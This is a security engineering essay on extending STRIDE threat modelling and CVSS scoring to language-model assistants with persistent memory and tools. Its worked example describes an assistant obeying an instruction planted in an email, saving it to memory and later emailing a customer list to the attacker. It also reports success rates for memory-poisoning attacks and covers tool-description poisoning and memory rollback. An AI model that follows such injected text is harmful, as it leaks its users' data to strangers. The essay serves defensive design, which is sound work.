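# Applying STRIDE threat modelling and CVSS vulnerability scoring to language-model systems with persistent memory and tools

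## What STRIDE and CVSS are, and the systems in question

STRIDE and CVSS are established software security tools. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that engineers use while designing a system to find out what could go wrong. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is used later to turn the description of a known flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. Both were developed around operating systems, websites and databases. Security teams now also have to assess assistants and agents that run on large language models, keep memory between sessions and act on other systems through tools.

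### STRIDE

The six categories come from Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented them as a model for every Microsoft product team to use at the design stage, with products like Windows NT, Exchange and Office in mind. The paper ran in an internal company journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for over a decade.

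Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is any possible event, malicious or accidental, that would harm the system. A vulnerability is the "unfortunate characteristic" that makes the threat possible. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. STRIDE sorts threats and CVSS scores vulnerabilities, so CVSS may not be able to rate a STRIDE finding.

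Each letter stands for the loss of one property a secure system should have. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, published the company's teaching version of the list in *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007). The table follows his definitions and adds a hypothetical example of each threat in an online shop.

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | In a web shop |
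|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as someone or something else | A thief shops with a customer's stolen login cookie |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | An outsider alters prices in the catalogue |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | A customer denies an order and the shop has no record to settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to it | An error page shows a visitor details of the database |
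| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | A flood of searches makes the shop unusable |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | An ordinary customer gets into the administration page |

The categories overlap. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter of a University of Wisconsin course text, gives the example of an attacker who poses as an administrator and so also gains the administrator's powers, which is both spoofing and elevation of privilege. The overlap does little harm in practice, because the categories exist to help people notice threats, and they can do that even when a threat fits two of them. The chapter also points out that no category covers physical harm, such as a medical device injuring a patient.

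Microsoft's teams at first used the list to prompt brainstorming. Shostack found that brainstorming went much better with more structure, and the structure that Microsoft settled on was "STRIDE per element". Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, set out the procedure. The team starts by drawing a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: outside parties (people and systems beyond the designers' control), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Then the team goes through the elements one at a time, and the kind of element determines which letters to ask about:

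- outside parties: spoofing and repudiation
- processes: all six
- data stores and data flows: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service

Unlike other data stores, logs are also subject to repudiation, because an attacker who deletes a log can deny what he did (Shostack, 2008, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*). For each threat on the resulting list, the team redesigns the system, adds a defence or accepts the risk. Finally, it checks that the diagram still matches the code. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

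The pairing of elements with STRIDE letters comes from two Microsoft engineers' unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities, not from theory, so it reflects where problems had clustered in the software of the time. Shostack does not claim that the pairing is universally valid, and he suggests that other organisations extend or replace it. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, he answered that he claimed only that it was useful. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case their teams found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. This is a company's account of its own practice, with no comparison group, but it is a fair reason to try the method.

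For example, *Template Sample* (Meier, Mackman and Wastell, 2005) describes an online shop, a web application with a database, where anonymous visitors browse and search, customers log in and order, and catalogue administrators edit the products. A simple diagram of the shop has two outside parties (customer and administrator), one process (the web application), one data store (the database) and six flows, one in each direction between the application and each of its three neighbours. Two STRIDE letters apply to each outside party, six to the process, three to the data store and three to each flow, which makes 31 questions.

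Most of these questions take a minute to answer. Someone could pose as the customer by capturing the cookie that keeps her logged in. Someone could also read the data sent from her browser to the shop by eavesdropping on the network, unless the shop encrypts the connection. The worst threat is to the web application itself. In an SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form, and the application passes them to the database, which executes them. The visitor can then read or change whatever the application can.

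Meier and colleagues list ten threats to their shop without sorting them by STRIDE category. None of the ten is repudiation or denial of service, even though one of the shop's stated objectives is to be available 99.99 per cent of the time. The document is a sample that shows readers a format, so the omissions are weak evidence about its writers' skill, but checking the list against STRIDE would reveal them.

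### CVSS

CVSS gives software makers, security firms and their customers a common way to describe how severe a vulnerability is. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports computer-security incident response teams, owns the standard. The current edition is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

A CVSS score measures severity, not risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do to the organisation. FIRST leaves the number of customers affected, the money lost and the legal consequences outside the standard, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. *Vulnerability Metrics*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of known flaws, also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." A high score can reflect missing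 information, because NVD staff assume the worst for every metric and rate a vulnerability 10.0 if the vendor announces it without giving details.

An analyst describes the flaw by choosing a value for each of eleven base metrics, five for how an attacker exploits it and six for the damage.

| Base metric | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
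| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get around security measures in the target | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on particular conditions in the running system | None, Present |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must hold beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None, Passive, Active |
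| VC, VI, VA | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system | High, Low, None |
| SC, SI, SA | The same losses in subsequent systems | High, Low, None |

The vulnerable system is the one that contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are any others harmed through it. FIRST separates systems by function, so a smart speaker and a database that serves only that speaker count as one system. The shop's database is likewise part of the shop, so an SQL injection that exposes and alters customer records harms only the vulnerable system.

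The analyst writes the chosen values down as a vector string, which starts with the CVSS version and then gives each metric's abbreviation and value, separated by slashes. For that SQL injection, open to any visitor from anywhere on the internet, the five exploitation metrics could read `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`, and the six for the damage `VC:H/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector string with it, so that readers can see how the score was derived and dispute it. A calculator turns the string into a score, which falls into one of five bands: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

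The base score describes the flaw itself and assumes a reasonable worst case across all the places where the software might run. Three more groups of metrics surround it:

- The Threat group holds a single metric, for whether attackers are already using the flaw or a demonstration of an attack is public.
- With the Environmental group, an organisation adjusts the score to its own installation, for instance because a firewall blocks the attack or because the data are unusually sensitive.
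- The Supplemental group adds information, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack, and never changes the number.

FIRST asks publishers to label each CVSS score by the metrics used: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE for base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE for all three. Most published scores are CVSS-B because product makers cannot know their customers' circumstances.

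CVSS 3.1 is still widely used, but its scores do not convert directly to version 4.0 scores. Version 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system and to subsequent systems separately. Version 3.1 used a metric called Scope to record whether the damage crossed into a part of the system under different access control, and if it did, the analyst rated the damage only where it was worst. Its Attack Complexity metric covered both defeating a security mechanism and waiting for the right conditions; version 4.0 moves the second to a new metric, Attack Requirements. User Interaction now has three values instead of two. The Temporal group became the Threat group, with one metric instead of three. Expert rankings of severity replaced the scoring formula, but the severity bands are unchanged.

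### How an assistant with memory and tools works

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its context window is everything it takes in before producing its next output, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and anything else the surrounding software adds. When a session ends, the model itself retains nothing from it.

Persistent memory lets a language-model system keep information between sessions. In a memory write, the system saves text outside the model, either because the model requests it or because a background program summarises the conversation. In a memory read, the system fetches saved text and puts it back into the context window, usually at the start of a later session or when a related subject comes up. Some systems keep a plain file of notes, while others use a vector datastore, a database that finds entries by similarity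 of meaning. The assistant appears to remember because the saved text is in its context window.

Tools work through text as well. The developer places a tool description in the context window, stating the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. To look up a customer, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and the details of the request. The model cannot carry out the call itself. The tool connector, which is ordinary software, reads the call, queries the database with its own login and returns the answer. This tool result goes into the context window, where the model reads it and either makes another call or replies to the user. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical agent as this kind of loop, in which it plans, acts and calls tools, with short-term memory for the current task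 and a long-term store.

All these texts reach the model as one sequence. Developers mark where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, and train models to give outside text less authority. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and no mechanism forces the model to treat a retrieved email purely as information.

Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, placing text in the context window that changes what the model does. In direct prompt injection, a user types this text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never uses the assistant puts the text in an email or on a web page, the system retrieves it, and the model follows it as an instruction. Either kind can lead to memory poisoning, in which false facts or instructions are saved to persistent memory and affect later sessions, even after the injected text has left the context window. Lazer and colleagues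 count memory poisoning among the systemic risks of agents and argue that most current controls are designed for systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by a person.

### The office assistant and its flaw

One hypothetical but ordinary example is an office assistant that reads an employee's mail and web pages, keeps persistent memory, sends mail on her behalf and queries the company's customer database. It has a flaw whose effects unfold over two sessions.

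1. A stranger emails the employee. Below a routine enquiry about prices stands a line meant for the assistant: the auditors need the full customer list with every monthly report, at the following address, and the assistant should remember this.
2. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The mail connector returns the stranger's email as a tool result, and the text enters the context window.
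3. The model follows the line and saves the instruction in persistent memory. Its summary mentions an enquiry about prices.
4. Three weeks later, in a new session, the employee asks for the monthly customer report. The system puts the saved instruction back into the context window along with her other notes.
5. The model queries the database, writes the report and emails the customer list to the stranger.

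Every connector worked as designed. The database answered a query from an authorized account, and the mail server sent a message from a legitimate sender. The stranger never logged in to anything, and the employee might already have deleted the stranger's email by the time the data left. In Kohnfelder and Garg's terms, the vulnerability is that a stranger's text can become a standing instruction, and the damage is the loss of the customer list.

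### What both methods take for granted

STRIDE and CVSS carry over some assumptions from the software they grew up with, and the office assistant strains four of them.

Conventional software can separate code from data. Kohnfelder and Garg list running untrusted data as code under elevation of privilege. This typically results from a programming error, and a programmer can prevent it. The shop described by Meier and colleagues does so in the standard way. It accepts a search text only if the text is under 50 characters and consists of letters and numbers, and it passes the text to the database as a single parameter, which the database searches for but never executes. The office assistant has no equivalent of that parameter, because the employee's request and the stranger's email reach the model in the same form. A filter that admitted only letters and numbers would barely hinder the stranger,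 who could still write instructions without punctuation.

Behaviour is also supposed to be repeatable, since low Attack Complexity in CVSS means that the attacker "can expect repeatable success". Language models commonly choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same email may plant its instruction on one attempt and fail on the next. FIRST allows for some chance under Attack Requirements, where its example is the race condition, a bug that an attacker can exploit only if two events happen in the right order. An engineer can name the condition that determines whether a race condition can be exploited, but for the stranger's email, a tester can usually report only how often it worked with one wording and one version of the model.

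Both methods are also best suited to flaws in a single component. The per-element procedure examines each part of the diagram separately, and a base score describes a single vulnerability. STRIDE's developers knew that this was a simplification. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote of attacks in which "one minor break-in leads to another", and Hernan and colleagues concede they cannot show that components that each resist spoofing will still resist it when combined. The simplification often works well enough for older systems. SQL injection, for example, is caused by the code that builds the query. But the office assistant's mail connector, memory and database connector could each pass inspection, because the harm comes from the route the text takes through all of them.

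Both methods also reflect an expectation that flaws will be fixed with patches. Shostack describes Microsoft's list of threats as focused on problems "for which Microsoft issues updates", and version 3.1 of CVSS lowered a score by five per cent once an official fix existed. FIRST dropped that adjustment from version 4.0, noting that analysts usually set it to Official Fix. The expectation was reasonable for software in which correcting the code removes the vulnerability. The developer of the office assistant could forbid memory writes in any session that has read outside mail, which would stop the next stranger from planting an instruction. But the instruction already in memory would remain, and the assistant would keep sending out the customer list every month until someone found and deleted the instruction.

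## Drawing a data-flow diagram that includes memory and tools

A conventional diagram would hide the parts involved in the office assistant's flaw. If the team drew the assistant in the same way as the online shop, it would be a single process with arrows to the employee, the mail system, the web, the customer database and a memory store. They would ask all six STRIDE questions about that process, but nothing in the drawing would lead them to ask how a sentence in an email becomes a note in memory. They have to draw the steps inside the process to see that.

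In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew such a diagram for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to files, the browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts. They drew the software around the model as separate components, including a prompt builder, a memory writer, a tool dispatcher and a permission gate. At each trust boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits between them. From the answers and published OpenClaw security advisories, they wrote rules for two programs that scan source code for flaws. When tested on 217 later advisories, the new rules raised one scanner's detection rate from 22 to 67 per cent and the other's from 14 to 75 per cent. This result is a good reason to draw these components separately, although all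 the advisories concern a single agent and the rules raise many false alarms on live code.

### What to add

The context assembler, the software that fills the context window, needs its own place in the diagram because it is the last component that handles the developer's instructions, the user's request, saved notes and tool results separately. Microsoft advises teams threat modelling AI applications to map how the system assembles prompts, memory and context, and to work from the system as it operates, since design documents simplify it.

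The memory write path is often several paths. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four:

- The model obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The developer's instructions contain a standing policy, such as "save important information", and the model decides what qualifies.
- The system condenses the conversation into memory when the context window fills up or the session ends, which is called compaction.
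- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

Each way of writing to memory has a different trigger, so each needs its own arrow. A designer who draws only the explicit instruction will overlook compaction, which an attacker can trigger with a document long enough to fill the context window. Dash and colleagues tested 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model. When attacks repeated a message so that compaction would preserve it, the message entered memory 45 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 85 per cent on HERMES.

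The diagram should show on the memory read path whether the system loads memory automatically or the model has to search for it. HERMES loads its memory into the context window at the start of every session, and 65 per cent of successfully planted entries influenced a later session. In OpenClaw, where the model must call a search tool, 17 per cent did. The two agents also differ in other ways, so automatic loading may not explain the whole gap.

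Where the saved text goes in the context window also matters. Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and the compromise lasted across projects, sessions and reboots. The attack began with a routine developer workflow, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article from the software security group OWASP. Anthropic's fix removed the capability from the system prompt, the part of the context window that holds the developer's instructions.

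The diagram may need more than one box for memory. *Agent memory*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, notes that developers use the word for conversation history, files of standing instructions, searchable document collections, saved workflow states and stores shared by several agents. These have different writers and readers, so the diagram should show them as separate data stores.

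The model reads tool descriptions, but designers tend to leave them off a diagram because they look like documentation. *Why MCP security is different* describes a case involving the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One tool's description contained an instruction to send out a user's messaging history through a different tool that the user had also approved. Neither tool had a software bug. If an outside supplier writes the descriptions, the supplier's text appears in the model's context alongside the developer's own instructions.

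A tool call and its result need separate arrows, because the model writes the call but the result may contain text written by a stranger.

Data-flow diagrams have no symbol for credentials, so the simplest solution is to write each credential and what it permits on the arrow where the connector uses it. The label "logs in with an account that can read every customer" is much more informative than "reads customer database". Zhang and colleagues found that every component of OpenClaw runs with the full privileges of the user who started it, so no internal barrier would contain a fault in any component.

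The diagram should show the model as a process. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) decided against drawing it as a data store, partly because the per-element checklist would then omit spoofing and elevation of privilege. But they would have drawn a model rented from another company as an outside party, for which the checklist includes only spoofing and repudiation. That would be a mistake for the office assistant, because it removes tampering and elevation of privilege from the list at the point where the stranger's text takes effect. A team that rents its model can draw the model as a process and the company that hosts it as an outside party. *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (2026), which presents a diagram style from industry projects, also shows the model explicitly, so that teams can note its version.

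### The office assistant as a table of flows

A table can hold the same information as a drawing and is easier to update. This version of the assistant has three outside parties (the employee, people she corresponds with and websites), eight processes (the context assembler, model, tool dispatcher, memory writer, memory reader and three connectors) and three data stores (configuration, persistent memory and the customer database). The tool dispatcher reads the model's tool calls and passes each to the right component.

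| No. | Flow | What it carries | Whose words it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee → context assembler | Request | Employee |
| 2 | Configuration → context assembler | Developer's instructions and tool descriptions | Developer, connector suppliers |
| 3 | Memory reader → context assembler | Saved notes | Anyone whose text reached memory |
| 4 | Mail connector → context assembler | Emails, as tool results | Anyone |
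| 5 | Web connector → context assembler | Web pages, as tool results | Anyone |
| 6 | Database connector → context assembler | Customer records, as tool results | Staff, customers |
| 7 | Context assembler → model | The whole context window | Everyone above |
| 8 | Model → employee | Reply | Model, influenced by flow 7 |
| 9 | Model → tool dispatcher | Tool calls | Model, influenced by flow 7 |
| 10 | Tool dispatcher → memory writer | Text to save | As flow 9 |
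| 11 | Memory writer → persistent memory | New entry | As flow 9 |
| 12 | Persistent memory → memory reader | Stored entries | Anyone whose text reached memory |
| 13 | Tool dispatcher → mail connector | Message and recipient | As flow 9 |
| 14 | Tool dispatcher → web connector | Address to open | As flow 9 |
| 15 | Tool dispatcher → database connector | Query | As flow 9 |
| 16 | Correspondents → mail connector | Incoming mail | Anyone |
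| 17 | Mail connector → correspondents | Outgoing mail, from the employee's account | As flow 9 |
| 18 | Websites → web connector | Pages | Anyone |
| 19 | Web connector → websites | Page requests | As flow 9 |
| 20 | Customer database → database connector | Records | Staff, customers |
| 21 | Database connector → customer database | Queries, from an account that can read every customer | As flow 9 |

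The instruction in the stranger's email reaches persistent memory through flows 16, 4, 7, 9, 10 and 11. Three weeks later, it comes back through flows 12, 3 and 7. The model then fetches the customer list through flows 9, 15, 21, 20 and 6, and the list leaves the company through flows 7, 9, 13 and 17.

This assistant saves a note only when the model outputs a request to save one. If the product also summarised conversations in the background, the table would need another flow from the conversation to the memory writer.

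Under the per-element rules, the 35 elements in this more detailed diagram produce 126 STRIDE questions, compared with 31 for the online shop. Many are near-duplicates, and a team can answer them together for the three connectors, but the analysis will still take considerably longer.

### Where the trust boundaries go

A trust boundary belongs at the edge of the company's network, across flows 16 to 19, but it does not keep out the stranger's text, because the mail connector brings the email inside. Flow 7 then carries that text to the model along with everything else. A trust boundary drawn across an arrow cannot separate one part of the arrow's contents from another. Dash and colleagues list this shared context among the weaknesses that make memory poisoning possible, along with the model's inability to tell reliably which source a piece of text came from. Everything the model produces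 in flows 8 and 9 may therefore reflect the wishes of anyone who wrote part of its input.

Persistent memory also needs a boundary between sessions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the passage from memory to future sessions among seven conceptual boundaries in agent systems. A data-flow diagram has no time axis, so flows 11 and 12 look like neighbouring steps even if three weeks separate them. Labelling the arrows "this session" and "any later session" fixes this. Flow 3 can also affect the agent's actions. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes attacks in which saved text changes which tools the agent picks and how it proceeds, without the attacker breaching any privilege boundary.

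The main ways to deal with the mixed context window are to treat the model as untrusted, to label text by origin, and to check every memory write and tool call.

Treating the model as untrusted means drawing a boundary around it and handling flow 9 as though a stranger might have written it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) takes this position on access to memory. It recommends that deterministic software control that access, because prompting alone "is not a reliable security boundary". Enforcing the boundary makes the assistant less useful. The employee wants it to query the database and send mail, and the fraudulent report uses the same tools as a legitimate one. Someone has to write rules that distinguish the two, for instance by recipient, or the employee has to approve each action.

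*PerMIT* (2026) reduces the number of approvals by using two models. One plans and calls tools, while the other has no tools and reads the untrusted memory. The second model's findings reach the first only after a confirmation step, and all use of memory goes through seven fixed operations. The developer has to run a second model and accept a more restricted memory, and the outcome depends on whoever confirms the findings. An employee who reads "the auditors need the full customer list" might well click yes. *PerMIT* also allows a language model to do the confirming, which spares the employee the work but returns the decision to the kind of component that the stranger's text fooled.

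Labelling text by origin records where it came from. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes Spotlighting, a technique that isolates untrusted input within the prompt. Such labels are easy to add, but the model can ignore them. Dash and colleagues' benchmark labelled the malicious text as external data in domains such as email and web browsing, and told the agent not to trust it. Across the whole benchmark, attacks still reached memory 34 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 67 per cent on HERMES.

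Labels that ordinary software enforces are stronger. In *MemLineage* (2026), the host program signs each memory entry with a cryptographic key belonging to the user, the agent or another permitted writer. This requires managing the keys. A signature alone would not expose the stranger's instruction, because the assistant did write the entry, so the label must also record what the assistant had read beforehand. Applied strictly, that rule marks everything the assistant writes after opening one outside email as untrusted, including notes the employee wanted.

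The remaining option is to check each memory write and tool call, in flows 10 and 13 to 15. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which limits the private data that agents share, inspects each call after the model has filled in the details and before the call runs. It requires no changes to the model or the tools, but it is most accurate when someone has annotated each tool with the minimum information that tool needs. A single request can trigger 5 to 20 calls, so any delay from checking each one adds up. Microsoft 365 Copilot filters content before saving it to memory and checks that each explicit memory write matches what the user intended.

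Checks also make mistakes. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters against memory poisoning. The best caught 68 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. Another caught 52 per cent of attacks but flagged 45 per cent of harmless texts, which would make it unusable in an office. The best filter caught only 42.5 per cent of attacks written as plausible facts with no visible command. These filters examined incoming text, but Dash and colleagues argue for checks at the memory write instead, where software can compare an entry with what the agent is allowed to store. They did not measure how well such checks work.

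For the office assistant, the sensible choice is to draw the boundary around the model in every case and put the strictest checks on flows 10 and 13, where text becomes permanent or leaves the company. Labels are most useful as input to those checks. For example, a rule that blocks notes derived from outside mail needs labels to identify those notes.

### Eight boundaries in a healthcare system

Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare model is a detailed published example of applying STRIDE to this kind of system. They adapted an open-source health assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. Its Task Executor gathers patient records and material from outside services, and its Task Planner uses the language model to work out a strategy. A store called the Data Pipeline keeps intermediate results for both. Their data-flow diagram has five outside parties, 33 flows, seven processes,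 four data stores and eight trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What is inside | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patient or doctor | Input is untrusted |
| Healthcare Platform | Platform, patient database | Components trust each other |
| External Resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Exchanges are untrusted |
| Orchestrator | Task Executor, Task Planner, Data Pipeline | Components trust each other |
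| LLM Interaction | Language model | Exchanges are untrusted |
| External Communication | Outside repository of models | Repository is untrusted |
| Model Management | Model deployment, model store | Components trust each other |
| Data Logging and Metrics | Monitoring, logs | Components trust each other |

Drawing a boundary around the language model is a good decision that many designers would not have thought of. The weak point is the rule that goes with the table, under which Nagaraja and Bahsi treat every flow that crosses a boundary as suspect and generally do not directly analyse what lies inside one. Their follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), describes flows inside a boundary as "assumed secure due to mutual trust".

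Suppose the outside knowledge base returns an article with a hidden instruction. The article crosses into the Orchestrator, and the method covers that flow. The Task Executor then saves part of the article in the Data Pipeline, and the Task Planner later reads it. Both flows stay inside the Orchestrator, so the method treats them as secure, although the text is no more trustworthy than when it arrived. When the text crosses the boundary around the language model, it comes from the Task Planner, mixed with patient data and the planner's own instructions.

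Nagaraja and Bahsi partly cover this danger by listing tampering with the Data Pipeline as a threat to that store, and indirect prompt injection through the knowledge base as a threat to the model. But they leave out the route between the two, which runs through the flows that the rule skips. The follow-up partly fixes this by linking separate threats into attack paths, which it also uses to derive risk scores.

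It is reasonable to trust the operators of the components, but that trust should not extend to the text that passes between them. A store that keeps outside text needs its own trust boundary, even if the company owns the server and only company software can write to the store. In the office assistant, this applies to persistent memory, and to the customer database if customers fill in any of the fields themselves.

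### Who draws the diagram, and from what

Drawing all this by hand takes time and expertise. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) propose using a language model to write and maintain threat models for applications that contain language models. The method starts with a data-flow diagram based on design documents and requirements, then applies STRIDE, ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE) or OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The team then catalogues each relevant threat and adds the defences that ATLAS suggests.

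In the planned tool, a search component would supply the language model with design documents and earlier threat models, and a quality check would give the resulting threat model a "health score". When developers add a component, the tool would regenerate the threat model for the team to review. This would be useful for assistants because a new connector can open new routes into and out of memory.

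ThreMoLIA is still a proposal. In an early trial, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, received a description of a simple application and vague instructions, and responded by asking which framework to use. Today's models would do far better, but Jedrzejewski and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of a good threat model. A quality check that counts how many of the documented components the threat model covers will also fail to detect missing compaction or tool descriptions if the design documents never mention them.

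*Threat Modeling a Persistent Memory Store for AI Agents* (Hunter, 2026) examines memstore, a memory system that Hunter wrote for Claude Code. He describes it as a "high-trust, cross-session, cross-agent data store" inside the model's context loop. Every recall puts text into a prompt, and every stored fact came from the user, the model, or a tool result that may have originated outside the system.

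*Memstore* (2026), which collects Hunter's earlier posts, shows how many flows even a one-person project needs. After two months of daily use, the store held about 1,500 facts. A language model had written roughly a thousand of them by describing every function in his code. If any of that code came from other people, their comments could influence the descriptions and so reach memory without anyone asking the assistant to remember anything. The model can also search the store, but Hunter found that it often didn't, so he added small scripts that insert relevant facts before the model starts work. These scripts are convenient, but they also make the model more likely to read a planted fact.

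Memstore's diagram should also include a flow from each session back into the ranking, because the system records whether a recalled fact was helpful and uses this to rank facts in future. An attacker who could influence those judgements could push a planted fact towards the top. The diagram should also show that memstore keeps old versions of facts when new ones replace them. The old versions help an investigator find out when a false fact appeared, but the read path must reliably leave them out.

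Hunter wrote that the threat model was worth setting down "before the data store grows up". He published it in May, but the store had already passed 1,500 facts in March. Although Kohnfelder and Garg meant STRIDE for the design stage, a memory system can begin as a convenience and become critical before anyone has drawn a data-flow diagram of it.

### Checking the finished diagram

To check whether the diagram is ready for STRIDE, the team follows the arrows from every source of outside text to each memory store, then from each memory store to every action the system can take.

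For the office assistant, the first search finds three paths into persistent memory, from email, web pages and customer records, all of which pass through the model and flow 10. The second search finds that saved text can lead to an outgoing email, a database query, a reply to the employee, a new memory entry or a web request. A web request can send data out, because an address can contain data and the website's owner sees every address the assistant requests. Such a request is easy to overlook as an action because the assistant seems only to be reading.

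If either search finds nothing, the system is unusually restricted or the diagram is incomplete. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which tests memory attacks on an email assistant, names three features that make this kind of data theft possible: persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content, and a tool that sends data out. A diagram of a system with all three should show at least one complete route from untrusted content, through memory, to an outgoing message. A single two-way arrow between "assistant" and "memory" is not enough, because it doesn't show what triggers a write or when the system reads the entry back.

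The diagram also has to match the running system. A tester can put a harmless, distinctive phrase in an email and on a web page, use the assistant normally for a few sessions, and then search for the phrase in the memory store, the assembled context windows and the tool calls. Paraphrasing may disguise the phrase, so a made-up fact is a useful second marker. If either marker appears somewhere that no arrow leads to, the diagram is missing a flow. Audit logs can also help. Microsoft 365 Copilot records each memory update, and Microsoft says it aims to trace a memory from its source to its effect on later interactions.

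## Finding threats with the six STRIDE categories

Once the diagram has been checked, the team can start on the 126 questions. Many need no new thinking, since someone could steal the employee's password, read unencrypted traffic or delete a log just as they could in the online shop. Memory and tools add threats in which the attacker only has to supply text, without breaking into anything.

### Spoofing

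Spoofing normally means posing as another person or machine, and the usual defence is to authenticate whoever connects. The office assistant also has to deal with text whose stated source is false. The stranger writes in his email that the auditors need the customer list. A login check cannot stop him because he has not logged in as an auditor, and the model cannot reliably check whether his claim is true.

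Memory makes the false claim harder to spot. Once the assistant has saved the stranger's instruction alongside the employee's real preferences, the instruction will look like one of them in every later session unless the entry records its source.

Tools can also be impostors. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to systems that connect models to tools through that protocol. Its list of threats includes malicious tools whose names closely resemble legitimate ones, for instance through a look-alike character. If someone at the company installed a fake mail connector like this, the model might use it, and the connector's owner would receive the messages.

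The defence is to establish identity outside the model. Ordinary software should record the source of each memory entry in a separate field that the model cannot change. The tool dispatcher should call only connectors on a fixed list, and identify them by verified publisher rather than by name.

### Tampering

Tampering means changing data or code without permission. Memory poisoning fits this category well because it damages the integrity of a data store, but the attacker needs far less access than usual. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who is an ordinary user and cannot read or write the memory directly. His queries cause the agent to save malicious records, which then influence other users. The office assistant's attacker needs only an email address. A permission check on the memory store would not stop him, because the memory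 writer has permission to write. The team therefore has to ask who can influence what an authorised component writes.

An attacker can also tamper with memory by restoring an old version of it. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes an organisation whose agent keeps a file naming the outside service that may review confidential code. The first version approves one reviewer, and a later version revokes that approval. The attacker stops the agent and restores the first version, so the agent sends confidential code to the reviewer whose approval was revoked. Every line of the restored file is genuine, so a signature on each line would not reveal the attack. The system has to check that it has the latest version. The same fault could occur by accident in the office assistant if an administrator restored last month's backup and brought back an instruction that the employee had since deleted.

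The obvious target in a tool is its description. After the company approved the web connector, its supplier could add a sentence to the description telling the model to include recent notes in every page request. Huang and colleagues tested seven programs that connect models to tools, and five did not statically validate the descriptions they received. A simple defence is to keep a copy of each approved description and block the connector if the text changes. For memory, the assistant needs a check on the content of each write and a version number stored where restoring a backup will not overwrite it.

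### Repudiation

If a customer of the online shop repudiates an order, a record of who was logged in can settle the dispute. In the office, such a record is not enough. The mail server's log correctly shows that the employee's account sent the customer list to an outside address, but it has no trace of the stranger responsible. The employee truthfully says that she never asked for this.

The record therefore has to show whose text led to an action as well as whose account carried it out, starting with the memory write. If a memory entry has only a date, an investigator cannot tell whether the employee dictated it, the model inferred it or a stranger planted it. Tool logs have a similar gap, because the customer database records the connector's account but not the employee or session behind a query.

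*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity scheme for autonomous agents, treats repudiation the other way round, as a human owner refusing responsibility for what an agent did. An employee who really had asked for the list could blame a stranger's email, and the same record would help settle that dispute too.

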